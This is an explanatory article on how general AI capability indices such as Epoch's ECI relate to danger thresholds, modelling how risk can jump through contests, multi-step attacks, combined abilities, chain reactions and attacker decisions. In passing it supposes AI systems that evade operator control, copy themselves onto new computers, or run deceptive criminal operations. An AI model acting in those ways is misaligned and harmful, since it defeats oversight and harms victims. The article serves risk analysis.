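# General capability scores and danger thresholds in tracking AI risk

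## What do a capability index and a danger threshold measure?

Researchers and companies track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score for general ability, so anyone can graph successive models and see how fast the scores rise. A danger threshold is a level of one particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, beyond which a developer or regulator wants stronger safeguards. Unlike the index, which can show small differences between models, the threshold shows only whether a model has passed that level.

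Two recent models show how a capability index differs from a danger threshold. The research institute Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is about 12 points above GPT-5, a model from August 2025, but the score doesn't show whether Fable 5 could take over a hospital's servers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. This announcement does concern that kind of ability, but it doesn't cover how good Astra is at chemistry or law.

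### How the index turns many tests into one number

AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test models, are useful for comparing models only for a short time. When a test is much too easy or much too hard, models of very different ability get almost the same score. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only 1% of the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for an American mathematics competition. Scores are now near the maximum even on much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, so a better model could score at most two percentage points higher.

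Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with at least four scores. No model had taken every test, but enough had taken several to put easy old benchmarks and hard new ones on the same scale. Similarly, two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings because they have played the same opponents.

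Each model m gets a capability C and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope 0.2. A model at 145 scores about 27%, a model at 150 scores 50%, and a model at 155 scores about 73%. A ten-point difference matters much less far from the middle, where a model at 120 scores about 0.2% and one at 130 scores about 2%. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do nearly all of them, and the curve is steep.

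A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The calculation does not use release dates or the amount of computing power used in training, so any regular trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot really capture what a model can do. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results is 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

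### A scale fixed by convention

The numbers have no natural unit. Adding 50 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, because the formula contains only the difference between them. Multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every slope by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale. They gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method for its public index but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to get convenient figures.

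The spacing between index values is a deeper choice. Publishing 2 raised to the power of ECI/5 instead of the ECI would not change the ranking of the models, and the predicted scores would also stay the same if the formula were rewritten to match. But the graph over time would change from a straight line to a curve that rises more and more steeply.

That alternative is close to a widely used measure, the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with capability, with an R² of 0.85. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five index points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit this ratio. They are 24 points apart, and METR's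 2025 estimates, reproduced by Epoch AI, give them time horizons of about 5 minutes and 137 minutes, a difference of a little under five doublings.

At that conversion rate, an index that gains a steady 14 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows about sevenfold a year for the same models. Whether progress looks smooth or steady therefore depends on the chosen scale, and a scale built to fit benchmark scores has no special connection with harm. Epoch AI itself warns that even if the ECI is linear, the things people care about may not be linear in it.

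### How regular the rise has been

On its own scale, the ECI has risen fairly steadily, with one change of pace. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and the lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The change came at roughly the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer.

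A speed-up since 2024 looks likely, but 17 data points are too few to tell whether progress accelerated in a single month or had been accelerating throughout. When Epoch AI refitted the lines on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times for the speed-up and between March 2023 and August 2024 for its date. Ho and colleagues had found a speed-up of 1.95 times in the same month, using very similar data. But when they ran their detector on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. In its analysis, Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

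Epoch AI reports a linear trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the start of September 2026, the highest score in its table was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

Up close, the line rises in steps, partly because companies release models at intervals. GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5, the previous record holder. The record then hardly moved for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points in December 2024. From then until Fable 5, no record holder beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is half the width of the uncertainty interval around Fable 5's score. The measurements are too coarse to distinguish steady progress from a series of small jumps. They would very probably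 have shown a jump of 15 points, equal to a full year's progress, but no model in the table made one.

### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit that companies and officials often confuse. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer needs additional safety measures. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is one example. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a combination of likelihood and severity.

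Older industries have long used risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent for AI might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. People use the term loosely. Koessler and colleagues point out that in 2023 OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for limits it had defined by what a model can do.

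Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds because a model's abilities are easier to test than the harm it will cause. A risk model connects the two by describing how an ability could lead to damage. In principle, a company first decides how much risk it will accept, then uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that amount, and sets its capability threshold there. The threshold need not mark a jump in ability, so a model just above it may be barely more capable or dangerous than one just below.

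Risk depends on more than a model's capability, which Koessler and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for it. They say risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how skilled and willing they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared society is. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much these factors matter.

Suppose that 200 criminal groups attempt a certain cyberattack each year. With ordinary tools 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim 10 million dollars, so that the expected harm is 40 million dollars a year. A new model raises the success rate to 5%. Uplift is the improvement that an AI system makes to a person's or group's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have, and here it comes to three percentage points. If all 200 groups use the model, expected harm rises by 60 million dollars.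 The same model in other circumstances adds far less:

| Circumstance | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| All 200 groups can use the model | $60 million |
| Only 20 groups can get access | $6 million |
| All have access, but the model refuses to help nine groups in ten | $6 million |
| All have access, but better defences hold the success rate to 2.5% | $10 million |

The refusals in the third row reflect what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. These tendencies matter even more in scenarios without a human attacker, where the danger depends on the model's own behaviour instead of a criminal's intent. One example is a system that evades its operators' control, a danger that Koessler and colleagues describe as more speculative. A developer who tests only whether a model can carry out an attack does not measure these tendencies. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024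 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was.

### Three things that people call a jump

A claim that AI has "jumped" may refer to the capability index, to one ability or to expected harm, and each can change without the others changing.

The index jumps when a new model scores well above the trend set by earlier models. If the trend is 14 points a year, a model that beat the old record by 10 points would deliver more than eight months of progress at once. Even a jump that large would not establish that dangerous abilities had improved. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the jump could come largely from abilities that have little bearing on dangerous tasks such as handling viruses.

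An ability can also go from rare to reliable while the index rises at its usual pace. Figures from Epoch AI show how this looks for two mathematics tests:

| Model | Release | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 1% | no score |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 141 | 73% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 87% | 25% |

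Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the index rose by 11 points, and the models went from solving the competition problems occasionally to solving them usually. The next 9 points raised that success rate far less, while scores on FrontierMath were only beginning to rise. This pattern follows from the formula, in which a score changes fastest as the model's capability passes the difficulty of the test, wherever that is on the scale. (The two scores for o1 come from runs at slightly different settings.)

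It also gives a rough idea of how long the transition takes. Going from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 requires a gain of 22 index points, which is about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. With a slope of 0.6, it takes just over six months. Slopes are steep when a test's tasks are all about equally hard, and a dangerous ability that consists of one narrow job may be more like such a test than like a broad exam. If so, it would become reliable faster than you would expect from most published benchmark curves.

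The index is a poor guide to exactly when this happens for a given model. In the same data, one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 both score about 136, yet the Claude model solves 22% of the competition problems and the DeepSeek model 51%. A highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite great skill in its own field. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which includes tests that the general index leaves out.

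Expected harm can jump even when no model has improved. In the invented example of the criminal groups, if the developer at first lets only 20 of the 200 groups use its model, the extra harm is 6 million dollars a year. If someone then publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, anyone with suitable computers can use the model. All 200 groups now have access, and the extra harm rises tenfold to 60 million dollars a year. The model's index score and its position relative to any capability threshold don't change.

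Real outcomes are harder to classify. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Unlike a rise in a benchmark score, this was a jump in a real-world outcome. Whether harm also jumped depends on whether attackers or defenders found the flaws first, because owners can repair a flaw once it is disclosed.

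## How can risk jump while a capability index rises smoothly?

A threshold effect is a large change in an outcome that comes from a small change in an underlying quantity. At least six mechanisms can produce threshold effects in AI risk while the capability index rises at its usual rate. Some produce much sharper changes than others.

### Contests

An intruder's chance of breaking into a network depends partly on the skill of the people who guard it, so a break-in is a kind of contest. The best records of contests between people and machines come from chess. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use for their ratings, a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's can expect this share of the points:

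expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The Elo formula in chess converts a rating lead into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. Its curve has the same S-shape as the benchmark formula behind the ECI. Equal players expect 50% each, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 382 points gives 90%. A program that starts 382 points behind a grandmaster therefore has an expected score of 10% and must gain about 763 points to reach 90%.

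*Horses*, the text of a talk published in December 2025, uses chess as an example of steady progress that brings sudden equivalence with humans. Its author, Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, says computer chess improved by 50 rating points a year for 40 years. He also says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later. These figures are inconsistent, because that reversal requires a gain of about 763 points, which would take about 15 years at 50 points a year. To do it in ten, programs would have needed to gain about 76 points a year.

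Chess program ratings support the yearly rate. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the Swedish Chess Computer Association has ranked programs since 1984, when the best one was rated 1631. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best rating had reached 3558 by July 2020, a gain of about 53 points a year. The rise was also regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump on the same list worth ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from faster test computers.

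The dates are the weak part of Jones's example. In a ChessBase article with data up to 2003, the statistician Jeff Sonas put the best grandmasters about 300 points ahead of the best programs a decade earlier, enough to win a 100-game match by roughly 85 to 15. He found that by 2003 the two sides had been level for about five years, so a top grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win about half the points. In September 2008 the leading program on the Swedish list reached 3238, which was 387 points above the best human rating of 2006. The programs' expected score against top grandmasters therefore took about 15 years to rise from 15% to 90%, as the formula predicts, although ratings that programs earn against each other may not reliably predict their results against people.

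Whether 15 years counts as sudden depends on the comparison. Programs needed about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, by AI Impacts' estimate, and the swing against the strongest players took less than a third of that. For any logistic contest, the time to go from 10% to 90% is

years = 4.4 / (slope × points gained per year).

Doubling either the slope or the pace halves the time. Elo's curve is very shallow, with a slope of 0.0058 per point. A contest with a slope of 0.2 on the ECI's scale, as in the earlier benchmark example, would take about a year and a half at 15 index points a year.

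When two players are closely matched, a small gain in skill changes the odds of winning a long match much more than the odds of winning one game. Suppose they play a match of 101 independent games with no draws. A lead of 70 Elo points gives the stronger player a 60% chance of winning each game but about a 98% chance of winning the match. A program that gained 50 points a year on its opponent could therefore go from about a 2% chance of winning the match to about 98% in under three years, while its chance of winning a single game rose only from 40% to 60%. Something similar could happen in a long struggle over a network, if the side that wins most of many small encounters wins overall.

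### Long chains of steps

An attack on a company might require 32 steps in a row, from finding a way in to stealing passwords and taking over one machine after another. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^32. The chance of success is 3% when p is 0.90, 19% when p is 0.95, 52% when p is 0.98 and 72% when p is 0.99.

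To connect this with the index, suppose that a model with index score C completes a single step with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − 140)/5)).

The 140 and the 5 are invented. With these values, 15 index points, or about one year of recent progress, make the following difference:

| Index score | Success on one step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 2% |
| 155 | 95% | 21% |
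| 160 | 98% | 56% |
| 165 | 99% | 81% |

A developer who tested only single steps would see scores rise from 88% to 99% and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Yet a single release that raised the index from 155 to 158, a step no larger than several in the ECI's recent history, would double the success rate of the full attack from 21% to 42%.

Requiring a chain of steps mostly delays success and makes its rise only moderately steeper. In this example, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes 22 index points for a single step and just under 16 for the 32-step attack. Making the chain ten times longer adds almost nothing to the steepness but shifts the whole curve to the right by about 11.5 points, or nine months of progress. The success rate stays close to zero during that time, so someone who judged the danger by completed attacks would see little reason for concern.

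In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that p^n comes close to describing real AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking many actions. He looked at METR's results for agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, and found that a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted them about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

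On this theory, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and its horizon at 99% reliability is about 70 times shorter. The horizon would have to double six times before an agent that completes a task half the time could complete it 99% of the time. If each doubling corresponds to five index points, as Epoch AI estimated, that would take about two years at 15 points a year. An attacker who can't tolerate a single failure would therefore have to wait long after agents first succeed at the task.

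In METR's own results, success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. Going from 10% to 90% success on a task of fixed length should take 22 index points with a constant failure rate but 32 to 41 with METR's curve, which is two to three years at 15 points a year.

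Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as it gets further into a task. The decline is even stronger for humans in the same data. Ord also warned that two curves that fit METR's results about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

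Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Some tasks are much harder per minute than others. Even if the risk were constant within every task, the long tasks that agents still complete would tend to be the easy ones, so the average risk would appear to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that the same curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works.

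If success depended mostly on luck, repeated attempts at the same task would often end differently. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that all the runs had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, Zhao estimates that the likelihood of failure rises more than proportionally with task length. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Zhao's estimates also require assumptions that nobody can check with these data. He is the preprint's only author and relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, though he says he checked the results.

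If Zhao's estimates are right, models become reliable at an individual task much faster than the average over many tasks suggests. His typical values for the leading models imply that the success rate on one task would rise from 10% to 90% after about two doublings of the time horizon. At the same conversion rate, that would take seven to nine months, assuming that a better model's horizon grows by the same factor on every task. METR's overall curve could still take years to rise that much, because models would become reliable at different tasks at different times. For a particular dangerous task, the relevant figure is seven to nine months.

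### Mistakes, recovery and second attempts

The p^n formula also assumes that one uncorrected error makes the whole task fail. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models on artificial tasks with a known number of steps. A p^n-type formula fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. The models rarely recovered from an error, and their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third.

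In one of these tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden trail by inspecting one point at a time. The open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four steps, 87% of the time with eight and only 13% with 16. If the success rate per step were constant, the model would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 steps, so its success fell faster than the simple formula predicts. These measurements are more useful than the paper's forecasts for real benchmarks, because the forecasts contradict its own formula. Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps from a reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

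An agent that gets better at repairing its errors can complete more long tasks, even if it makes just as many mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right at first and repairs a fraction r of its errors, so its effective success rate per step is 0.95 + 0.05r. It completes a 32-step task 19% of the time if it repairs no errors, 44% if it repairs half, and 72% if it repairs four in five. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes than a version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. This kind of improvement might barely affect scores on benchmarks with short questions.

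Attackers can also often try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^m. At an index score of 150, the 32-step attack succeeds less than 2% of the time, but 50 attempts would have about a 58% chance of at least one success. When retrying is easy, a model can therefore become dangerous earlier, while it would still be rated unreliable on most tests. Retrying helps much less if the first failure alerts the victim, or if the attempts all fail for the same reason, as the agreement between METR's repeated runs suggests they often would.

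### Abilities that only work together

Some dangerous projects need several different abilities. A criminal operation run by an AI system might require it to break into computers, handle money and deceive people over several weeks. If success at each task is independent, the chance that the whole operation succeeds is the product of the separate chances. A system with a 95% chance of success at intrusion, 90% at handling money and 5% at long deception would complete the operation about 4% of the time. If only its chance at long deception rose, to 80%, it would complete the operation about 68% of the time.

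The change might hardly affect the general index. In a plain average of 38 benchmarks, the number that Ho and colleagues used, a rise of 75 percentage points on one test adds only about two points. The ECI isn't a plain average, but one test among many has limited influence on it too.

When abilities arrive at different times, the date of the danger is the date of the last one:

date of danger = max(date 1, date 2, date 3, ...).

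A system can carry out a project only once it has every ability the project needs, which usually happens later than people would guess from the abilities already present. If a project needs three abilities, each equally likely to arrive at any moment over the next six years, then on average the first arrives after a year and a half and the last after four and a half years. By then the other two may have developed well beyond what the project needs, so the first system able to carry it out may do it better than anyone had planned for.

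*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests long-term memory as a possible last piece. AI systems might lag behind in it and then improve sharply in practice "once the last piece clicks into place". This is a conjecture, and the page doesn't measure how far poor memory holds current systems back. The product rises no faster than the missing piece does, so it jumps only if that piece arrives abruptly, for example through a new training method or a tool that a company adds to an existing model.

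People can also supply abilities that a model lacks. A criminal who is good at deception may need an AI system only for the intrusion, so the danger can begin before the system has all three abilities. The last-piece mechanism therefore matters more for systems that act alone than for misuse by skilled people.

### Chain reactions

In a nuclear reactor or bomb, a splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new splits each split causes. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below one to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out now grows. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this example to show how the physics can be the same on both sides of a threshold.

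One starting event leads to k further events, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below one, the total number of events, counting the first, is

1 + k + k² + ... = 1 / (1 − k).

A k of 0.9 gives a total of 10 events and 0.99 gives 100. As k approaches one, the total grows without limit, and above one the sum has no finite value. The break appears only if the process runs for long enough, as the running totals show:

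| k | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million | no limit |

A process with a k of 0.99 is almost impossible to distinguish from one with a k of 1.01 after ten rounds, but after a thousand the first has ended and the second is enormous. The length of a round matters as much as k, because a thousand rounds take less than a day if each lasts a minute and more than 80 years if each lasts a month.

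The same arithmetic would apply to AI systems that copy themselves onto new computers, or to AI research in which each improvement helps to produce the next. Whether real systems could keep k above one in either case is a separate empirical question. If k rises gradually with capability, anyone who can count the events should be able to see it approaching one. The total number of events doubles each time the gap between k and one halves. For example, if k is 0.90 at an index score of 150 and rises by 0.01 with each point, the total goes from 10 at a score of 150 to 20 at 155, 50 at 158 and 100 at 159.

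Crossing such a threshold doesn't guarantee that every chain of events will keep growing. If each event causes 1.1 others on average, and the number varies according to a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent random events), about 82% of chains that begin with a single event still die out. With ten separate starts, however, the chance that at least one chain keeps growing is about 86%. In practice, "no limit" means that growth continues until some other constraint stops it, as when a computer worm runs out of machines to infect or a fire runs out of fuel.

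### Decisions to act

People may leave an ability unused for years and then adopt it quickly, once it is reliable or cheap enough. Suppose that one attempt at a fraud costs 20,000 dollars and a success brings in 1 million. If failure costs nothing more, an attempt pays on average when

success rate × 1,000,000 > 20,000,

which means a success rate above 2%. With the invented 32-step attack, a model at an index score of 150 falls just short and loses the attacker a little money. At 155 the average profit is about 190,000 dollars per attempt. If 200 groups share these costs and each tries once a year, the number of attempts goes from zero to 200 soon after the index passes 150.

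The number of successes jumps by much less. When the groups start, 2% of their attempts work, so there are four successes a year. The rest of the increase comes with later gains in capability. The jump is larger when attackers have more to lose. If every failure also costs a group 500,000 dollars in fines or lost equipment, attempts don't pay until the success rate reaches about 35%, which happens near an index score of 157 in the invented example. The penalty delays the groups by about half a year, but their first year then brings about 69 successes instead of four.

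A fall in price can have the same effect as a rise in ability. If the cost of an attempt drops from $20,000 to $2,000 and failure again carries no penalty, the required success rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, even if no model has improved.

The available examples of such switching come from ordinary business. Until late 2024, Jones and a few long-serving colleagues at Anthropic answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. In December Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80% of the questions Jones used to get had disappeared. By then Claude was answering about 30,000 a month, so low cost and easy access had also created much more demand. Horses in the United States declined more slowly. In Jones's account, 90% of them disappeared between 1930 and 1950, while engines improved by 20% a decade, or only 44% over the whole period. Jones gives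 no sources for the figures, and many other changes, such as better roads, would have affected people's decisions to give up their horses.

In both cases, buyers compared costs openly. Criminals have less information and face different risks, and a group may keep using a familiar method long after a better one appears.

### Defences that move

The danger from an ability depends on what stands in its way. If A is the strength of the attack and D is the strength of the defence, measured on the same scale, an attack might succeed with probability

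1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (A − D))).

If attack and defence both improve by 15 points a year, the success rate stays the same. If attack improves by 15 points a year and defence by 12, attack gains only three points a year on defence. With a slope of 0.2, the success rate would then take more than seven years to go from 10% to 90%, instead of a year and a half. The capability index measures attack but not defence, so it can rise at a constant pace while the danger stays level, falls or suddenly rises faster.

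Sonas described a standoff of this kind in his ChessBase article. Programs were clearly getting better, yet the best grandmasters had held them to a draw for about five years, and he concluded that the humans must have been improving equally fast. He thought the two sides might still be level ten years later. That turned out to be wrong. By 2006 the best program's rating exceeded the best human's, and serious matches between champions and computers soon ended. Five years of level results had been a poor guide to the next five. (They also rested on few matches, which could have hidden a slow change.)

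Defence can also lag because attackers get new tools first. If both sides use AI models that improve by 15 index points a year, but defenders adopt each one six months later, attackers are 7.5 points ahead. At a slope of 0.2, that lead raises their success rate from 50% to 82%. A one-year delay raises it to 95%. If defenders get the models six months before attackers, the rate falls to 18%. A company's decision about who receives a model first can therefore change the risk as much as several months of technical progress can.

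### What makes the change more gradual

Attackers and their targets vary, which spreads a sharp change over time. The ChessBase article reports that from mid-2001, programs easily beat human players rated below 2550 in seven tournaments in a row, while grandmasters above that level scored about as well as they had three years earlier. Whether an observer saw a sharp change therefore depended on which players they looked at.

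The size of the effect depends on how varied the targets are. If the contest has a slope of 0.2, as before, and the difficulty of the targets has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average success rate takes roughly two and a half times as long to go from 10% to 90% as it does against a single target. At 15 points a year, that takes between three and four years. The effect is weaker when thousands of targets run the same software with the same flaw, because an attack that works on one then works on all of them.

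An attacker who completes only 20 of 32 steps may already have stolen valuable data, so the next table compares the chance of completing the whole chain with the average share of steps completed before the first failure.

| Success on one step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average share completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 27% |
| 95% | 19% | 48% |
| 98% | 52% | 73% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% |

If harm grows with each completed step, it roughly triples between the first row and the last, but it grows by a factor of about 21 if it occurs only once every step is complete. The second assumption fits a weapon that doesn't work until its final part is in place. It fits fraud and data theft less well, and early attempts at those crimes would also give defenders something to investigate.

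Slow deployment makes the change even more gradual. Even if a new model makes an attack practical overnight, criminals still have to hear of the model, get access to it and build software around it. If groups adopt the model at an even rate over two years, only a quarter of them are using it after six months. Legitimate companies may also be slow to adopt it, which is a disadvantage when they need it for defence.

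Once attacks begin, victims repair the flaw, switch off the exposed service or pay for better security, and the success rate falls again. Harm may therefore rise only briefly, whereas a calculation that assumes fixed defences would predict a permanent rise. Victims can adapt only if they notice and survive the first attacks, so adaptation offers little protection against a single catastrophic event.

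### Steep slopes and true breaks

In a true discontinuity, even the smallest change in capability causes a large change in risk. The curves for contests, long chains, combined abilities and moving defences have no such break. At its steepest, the hypothetical single contest gains about five percentage points of success for each index point, and the 32-step chain gains about seven. Half an index point produces half that gain or slightly less. Slopes this steep can still lead to problems within a year, and a single release can raise a system's success rate considerably.

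An attacker's behaviour can change abruptly even when the chance that any single attempt succeeds barely changes. One who waits for a 2% success rate does nothing at 1.9% and acts at 2.1%, which can look like a true break in risk. Attackers with different costs wait for different success rates, so across many attackers the number who act rises gradually.

Only multiplication produces a sharp threshold when everything else varies smoothly. If each round is k times the size of the last, the total over unlimited rounds is finite when k is even slightly below one and grows without limit when k is even slightly above it. Over any fixed number of rounds, however, the total changes smoothly with k, so the practical danger depends on how quickly the rounds follow each other and how long they continue uninterrupted.

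## Do general capability scores track dangerous abilities?

In the invented 32-step attack, a model's index score alone determined how often it succeeded at each step. Real models with equal scores can differ widely, as the two models that scored 136 did on the mathematics competition. A general index is therefore useful for judging danger only to the extent that dangerous abilities rise and fall with it.

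### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI paired the benchmarks it tracks and calculated a rank correlation for each pair, using the models tested on both. A rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI reports 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its description of the method, where it also swaps the 0.79 and the 0.68, probably by mistake.

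Each benchmark agreed even better with the ECI. The median correlation was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. You might suspect that this is circular, because Epoch AI calculates the ECI from these same tests. A simplified calculation suggests that the overlap matters little. If K tests all have a correlation of r with each other, each of them has this correlation with their plain average:

√((1 + (K − 1)r) / K).

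If 17 tests correlate with one another at r = 0.73, each correlates with the average of all 17 at 0.86. Leaving the test itself out of that average lowers the correlation only to 0.84. The correlations with the index are high mainly because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single tests, so a test that agrees fairly well with many others agrees very well with their average.

None of Epoch AI's four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other") is about danger. If a dangerous ability correlates with ordinary benchmarks about as well as benchmarks from different categories correlate with each other (0.68), its correlation with an average of 17 of them would be about 0.79. This is a guess by analogy, and the figures behind it are rough because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of tests. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation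 of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on hazardous knowledge. It compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score computed from standard tests. One of the benchmarks was WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Models with higher general scores answered more of its questions correctly. The paper also found that many tests presented as measures of safety mostly measured general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety (hence the title). WMDP scores are easy to predict from a general score because WMDP is much like the academic tests used to compute it. The general score may be a worse guide to whether a model can carry out an attack, which is less like an exam.

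### What a high correlation buys

Suppose that somebody measures a dangerous ability on the same scale as the ECI, and that both have a spread (a standard deviation) of 10 points among the models of interest. A person who knows only a model's index score, and predicts the ability from it, will make errors with a typical size of

spread × √(1 − r²).

At a correlation of 0.9, the error is 10 × √0.19, or about 4.4 points. That is 3.5 months of progress at 15 index points a year. The next table gives the error for other correlations, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones, which makes little difference here.

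| Correlation with the index | Example | Typical error | In months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Benchmark that agrees best with the ECI | 2.8 points | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | Median benchmark | 4.4 points | 3.5 |
| 0.79 | Guess for an ability outside the index | 6.1 points | 4.9 |
| 0.46 | Benchmark that agrees worst with the ECI | 8.9 points | 7.1 |
| 0 | Unrelated ability | 10 points | 8.0 |

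Prediction error shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. The correlation has to reach 0.87 before predictions from the index have half the error of guessing the average every time.

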